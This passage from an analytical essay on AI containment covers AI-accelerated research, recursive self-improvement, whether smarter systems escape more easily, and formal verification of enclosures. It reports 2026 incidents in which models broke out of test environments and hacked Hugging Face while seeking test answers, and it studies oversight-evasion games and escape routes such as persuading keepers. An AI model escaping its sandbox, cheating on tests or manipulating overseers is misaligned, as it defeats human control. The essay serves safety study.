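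In early November, Anthropic wrote in documents for its share sale that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. Expected progress counts as well as observed progress, so a company can meet the threshold partly based on a forecast. METR's estimate is better evidence of what has already happened.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

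According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between its figures of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers combined. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make scores a poor way to compare them.

Experiments on individual programmers have given less impressive results. In early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. A later round showed some evidence of a speed-up, but METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. It also could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but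 calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

The 2025 result concerns much weaker models, so it is no evidence against a speed-up now. The problem with the later round matters more, because AI probably helps people who run several agents at once the most.

Even a large speed-up need not mean that AI is improving itself. AI can greatly speed up the work of people with good ideas while being poor at coming up with them. That would fit METR's finding about the most important parts of training, and it would mean that the self-sustaining process Good described has not begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says that recursive self-improvement is not here yet and is not inevitable.

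### How much faster are the researchers?

Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Research speeds up by less than that, because researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for results. If coding and everything else were equally important, and one could only partly make up for the other, eight times the code would make a researcher about $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times as productive. This estimate assumes the extra code is as useful as the old.

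Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, reasoned in the opposite direction, from faster progress back to faster researchers. Capability grows because companies use more computing power and find better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace while computing power grew at its old rate. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If those matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement with the same computers takes nine times the labour.

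Using a range of assumptions, Cotra gets a figure of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Redwood Research's earlier *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a broadly similar relationship, in which four times the labour speed makes progress 1.75 times as fast. Redwood then thought labour had really sped up only about 1.55 times, so if Cotra is right, the change has been very rapid.

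Cotra finds these numbers alarming because simply extrapolating the compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. A sceptic can use the same numbers to argue that extra labour adds little progress. If it takes ten times the labour to go twice as fast, the next doubling of speed may take another tenfold increase, and later doublings even more as ideas run out. Which reading is better depends on how much extra labour the next improvement in AI supplies, and nobody outside the companies has good data on that.

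### When the computers run short

Forethought's researchers have concentrated on the case where AI labour keeps growing but the stock of computers does not. *Three types of intelligence explosion* identifies a software loop, in which AI improves the algorithms and data that produce better AI. The other two loops involve making better chips and making more chips. The software loop can run fastest, but researchers need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, $\lambda$ is about a half, so $r$ is above 1 only if $\beta$ is below a half.

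Some economists hold a stricter view, that research moves only as fast as the slower-growing of its two inputs, labour and computing power. Extra labour then achieves almost nothing without extra computers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's finding refutes this. At Anthropic, labour grew much faster and progress became about twice as fast, even though growth in computing power did not speed up.

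Davidson is more cautious about what comes next. The shortage of computers could begin to matter at ten or thirty times the old amount of labour, even though it didn't at three times. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, which would tie software progress to hardware growth. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence that acceleration can continue, though a bottleneck can be hard to see before anyone reaches it.

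Davidson therefore separates two conclusions that people tend to draw together. He now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating after that, and thinks it "could go either way". His estimate implies that $r$ may be above or below 1, whereas the loop Naam describes has only a fifth to a tenth of the strength it needs to sustain itself.

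A year of acceleration cannot settle this disagreement. Progress should speed up while AI is taking over work from people, whatever $r$ is, just as a factory speeds up while installing machines. The exponent $r$ determines what happens once AI does all the work, and that stage hasn't arrived. Ord adds that even an exact measurement of $r$ today would apply only to today's range of capability, because returns can rise or fall later. Near the border, small measurement errors also change the prediction completely.

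Models increasingly get perfect scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Some measures can also become infinite without anything dramatic happening. For example, METR often reports the length of task that a model can complete reliably. A model that never failed at the kind of task tested would have an infinite score, although it might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas. Ord would rather have companies report their generation times, which are easier to define and more closely connected to whether growth can run away.

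Keepers may struggle to contain an AI whatever the value of $r$. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerated again. A doubling that used to take 12 months would then take four to six, so a container that needs six months of testing would have no margin.

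## Whether more intelligence gives more power to escape

Fast progress makes a container obsolete only if a more capable AI is better at getting out of it. That is plainly true at lower levels of capability, since a system that cannot write working code will not get past a barrier made of code. It is less clear that every further gain in intelligence adds to the power to escape.

### Three curves

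A graph of an AI's chance of escape against its capability could have at least three shapes.

The chance of escape could keep rising towards certainty as the capability gap widens. The arguments of Vinge, MIRI and Yampolskiy depend on something like this, although the chance only has to keep rising until the AI can beat the best container people can build. Containment would still fail if the chance levelled off after that.

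The power to escape could also rise with intelligence and then level off, because beyond some point a more intelligent system would find nothing more to exploit. People who think restriction can work must assume that it levels off. Some of their designs impose this limit, for example by allowing a system only twenty yes-or-no answers.

An AI's power to escape could also stay roughly flat as its intelligence rises, because defenders use AI too, so containment improves along with the system being contained. Drexler's plan for systems that check one another depends on this, as does much of Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism. They distinguish capability from power and count AI among the tools that make people more capable.

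The proposal to limit the capability gap makes most sense if the power to escape rises steeply with intelligence. If that power levels off early, a limit gives up a lot of benefit for little safety. If defenders keep pace, people need to limit only how much more capable the newest AI is than the AI that guards it. The computability theorem does not depend on which of these three cases is true.

One container can also involve more than one curve. Its walls, its software and its staff may respond quite differently to a cleverer prisoner.

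### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The most precise argument for a ceiling comes from chaos, the tendency of some physical systems to magnify tiny differences in how they start. Heninger (2023) worked through an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In the example, a ball moves at constant speed on a frictionless board and bounces perfectly off three round disks, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm and a gap $L$ of 5 cm from each of the others.

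Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance $d_0$ apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points whose angles differ by at least $d_0/R$, and they rebound in directions that differ by at least twice that. By the time they reach the next disk they are at least $2L/R = 5$ times as far apart as before. After $N$ bounces,

$$d_N \ge 5^N d_0.$$

An atom is about $10^{-10}$ metres across. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing the ball's starting position much more finely than that without making its speed less certain. After 12 bounces, an error the size of one atom has grown to

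$$5^{12} \times 10^{-10} \text{ m} \approx 2.4 \text{ cm},$$

which is more than the radius of a disk. The forecaster can no longer say whether the ball will hit the next disk in the middle or miss it altogether. More thought does not help, because the rules are already simple and fully known. Better instruments help only a little. Measuring the starting position a million times more precisely buys fewer than nine extra bounces, since $5^9$ is nearly two million.

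*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that this kind of reasoning would also show that people cannot make plans that work, since they too live among chaotic systems. Heninger himself points out that professional pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the board by catching it with the flippers and sending it up ramps where they know what it will do. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligence is not omniscience* concludes more generally that intelligence consists more in steering events than in predicting them. AI Impacts also accepts that the statistics of a chaotic motion may remain predictable when its exact path does not.

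These replies are right about an agent that can keep correcting its course, the way a driver does, but that requires feedback. An AI in a long conversation gets feedback and can adjust after every reply. If its keepers instead switch it off after one short answer, it has to predict how people will react and what will follow from their reactions. Chaos therefore gives keepers some protection if they allow only one answer, but very little if they allow a conversation. Even a single answer can be dangerous if its effect is easy to predict, as when the AI proposes a drug that is secretly a poison.

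### Limits that might be in the wrong place

Scarce data also limits what anyone can work out. Suppose a confined AI is estimating how often its keeper agrees to unusual requests, and the keeper's replies are its only information about people. After 100 requests, its estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 10,000 requests, and a more intelligent AI would need just as many. Chalmers's ban on input relies on this kind of limit. But companies train their models on a large share of what people have written, so such a model already contains a great deal of information about people before anyone confines it.

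Some problems seem hard for every computer, and most encryption depends on them. A common key length is 128 bits, which allows about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ keys. A machine that tried $10^{18}$ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. An attacker could avoid that search if the mathematics contained a shortcut. For nearly all the encryption in everyday use, nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but able people have looked for decades without finding one, which is evidence that none exists.

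In December 2026 that evidence proved weaker than it had seemed. ABC News reported in *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data is protected* (2026) that unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption. The companies told the US government. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*), so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are.

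The phrase in that title matters most for containment. The mathematics has not changed in the past year, so the true limit has not moved, but people had misjudged where it was. An enclosure whose safety depended on one of those problems would have been weak from the day engineers built it, and the best human cryptographers would probably have approved it.

Other presumed limits have held so far. The companies say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which are meant to resist quantum computers, according to CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing*. But those standards also rest on problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

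A few limits on what intelligence can do have been proved. If two people encrypt a message with a secret random key as long as the message, and use the key only once, the encrypted text fits every possible message of that length equally well. No intelligence can recover the message from the text alone, because the text doesn't contain the information. People containing an AI can rely on a limit like this however intelligent the AI is, provided that the real situation meets the conditions of the proof. Using the key twice, for example, would violate them.

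The physical world also sets limits. However intelligent an AI is, it cannot affect the outside world if nothing connects it to that world. Whether a particular building contains such a connection is a factual question, and its engineers may have overlooked one, as the cryptographers did. Even if good engineering closed every other route, a useful system would still have one through the people who act on its answers.

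### Weaker systems guarding stronger ones

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the curve directly. They had language models play games in which one player, the Houdini, tries to defeat oversight and the other, the Guard, tries to prevent it. The Guard is typically the less capable model. From the results they gave each model a separate score for each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

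$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}},$$

where $E_H$ and $E_G$ are the two players' scores. Equal scores give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard's chance is 9%, and at 800 points it is 1%. Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

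They expected skill at any game to stay flat until a model can play, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model plays perfectly. They checked this with a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who lands on 1, 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose. Once models had found the best strategy, greater general ability gave them no further advantage, as expected.

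The four games about oversight have no such solution.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more from greater general ability | Estimated Guard success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
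| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | Guard | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further as the guarded system gets stronger. They are also based on the best possible chain of guards, in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next.

A chain can help a lot if the game favours the Guard. Suppose that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point to either player's score. Against a Houdini 800 points above it in general ability, the Guard wins 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points each, the guards win each step about 76% of the time and all four about 33% of the time. Without the initial advantage, extra steps only add chances to fail, so a single step is best.

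The percentages are less informative than they look. A judge who guesses gets half the debates right, so 51.7% is hardly better than chance. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis did not do much better than 50% against the weakest Guards, so the 10% seems to come from extending the fitted lines to stronger models. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to produce code that worked, but they were no better at hiding what they had done. In Wargames, the Houdini's score barely rose with general ability, so the low figure there probably reflects a game that favoured escape from the start. In three of the four games, greater general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini, contrary to what the rising curve suggests.

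The games only partly resemble containment. They test whether a weaker mind can notice deception, which keepers need to do whenever they judge an AI's output, but they include no barrier that works even if no one notices the deception. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so a cleverer plan may have helped little if the narrator could not see why it was clever. Engels and colleagues caution that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, and note that they had to instruct the models to be deceptive. The differences between language models available in early 2025 are also a poor guide to the difference between people and an AI++, so the study is more useful as a method than as a forecast.

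The risk of losing control also depends on how often new generations of AI arrive. If each generation brings a 10% chance of losing control permanently, the chance of still having control falls below half at the seventh generation. That takes seven years if a new generation arrives each year, but only about fourteen months if one arrives every 60 days. Faster generations can therefore raise the risk per year even if containment works equally well each time.

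### The escapes of 2026

AI models have also escaped real containment. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when they broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test, and the models were looking for the test's answers so they could cheat (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it. The breach was serious, though Booth reports that its immediate consequences were limited.

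Anthropic has made a similar disclosure. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the July incident was an ordinary security failure. He says OpenAI had not designed its enclosure to hold hostile software. Engineers have known for decades that such enclosures eventually fail, so they put further barriers and monitoring behind them. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) gives this view some support. Expert assessments and benchmarks had already led Epoch AI, the research group Barry writes for, to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack.

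Others treat the incident as a warning about stronger systems. Observers told Booth that it was the first real case of an AI getting out of control in the way researchers had long feared. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, reported that OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

The two interpretations are compatible, since Horatau's is about the quality of one barrier and the other is about where the models are heading. A well-built enclosure might have held these two models, but we still would not know whether it could hold an AI+.

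Containment failures below any singularity threshold are better evidence about systems above it than containment successes are. If a model gets past a barrier, a more capable system with a reason to leave could presumably get past it too. But a barrier that holds a weaker model may still fail against a stronger one, so if the models had stayed inside in July, we would have learned almost nothing about whether an AI+ could be contained.

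The models left because the answers to a test were outside, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they wanted freedom. Their behavior fits MIRI's claim that an ordinary goal can give a system a reason to get out. The incident also shows how one of the companies most likely to build a singularity-level system set up a dangerous experiment when it was free to choose the precautions.

Measuring how steeply the danger rises with intelligence would require testing many models against the same obstacle, not observing one escape. ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI was running, comes closer to such a test. Each of its 898 tasks requires a model to turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. In the published results, which Willison quotes, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 120 and GPT-5.4 completed 54, while every other combination of model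 and software completed fewer than 15. Scores seem to be still rising, with the best at 17% and no sign of a ceiling. But Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, so skill at breaking in does not simply follow general progress.

### Defenders with the same tools

An AI that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender, which the third curve requires. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 potential flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck. Defenders may therefore know about a flaw long before they fix it.

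Better AI does not automatically help attackers and defenders equally. In July, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.

If people find and repair 99 of the 100 flaws in the software containing an AI, a sufficiently intelligent AI might still find the last one. By contrast, a proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind leaves none of that kind to find. For the software the proof covers, greater intelligence eventually stops adding to the AI's power to escape.

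These proofs used to take too much work for most software. The best-known example is seL4, a small program that forms the core of an operating system. Its verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The project took a billion lines of proof code, about 5,000 times as many as seL4, according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026).

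The comparison makes the newer work look somewhat better than it is. The proofs for seL4 show that the program does what its specification requires, while Claude's proofs show only that certain test programs built from the libraries will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Still, almost nobody could devote twenty years of expert labour to one small program, and proving important properties of all the software in an enclosure no longer seems far-fetched. As with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the keepers would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proofs.

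### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the conditions it specifies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the October proofs apply to 239 entry points, to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. A real chip can behave differently from the model, and an AI intelligent enough to understand the difference might be able to use it to escape.

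The specification can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark of 161 programming tasks with formal specifications and judged 80 of the specifications to be arguably mistaken, although the benchmark's creators had accepted every one. A program could be proved to meet one of those specifications and still do the wrong thing. Keles, who is very optimistic about formal verification, says he does not feel confident in a system just because somebody has verified it.

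This is a reason to keep enclosures simple. The rule "nothing leaves except one bit" is much easier to specify correctly than the behaviour of an ordinary software library, and people can read a short specification many times.

The largest gap in containment is the staff. Even if engineers prove that a door opens only on a keeper's command, they can't prove that the keeper won't give it. In three of Yudkowsky's five AI-box games, the gatekeeper gave in to a human playing the AI. Nobody knows at what point greater intelligence stops making an AI more persuasive, or whether that point comes before the AI could sway a determined keeper. The debate results are mildly encouraging, because more capable debaters did not fool the judges more often. But each debater had an opponent who could expose a misleading argument, and a confined AI talking to its keeper might not.

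As engineers prove more of the software correct, an AI trying to escape has more reason to target people instead. Operators can respond by taking decisions away from individuals. They can have a program check the answers, show people as little of the AI's writing as possible, and require several people to agree before anything leaves the enclosure. Each of these measures makes the system slower or less useful, and people still have to choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers.
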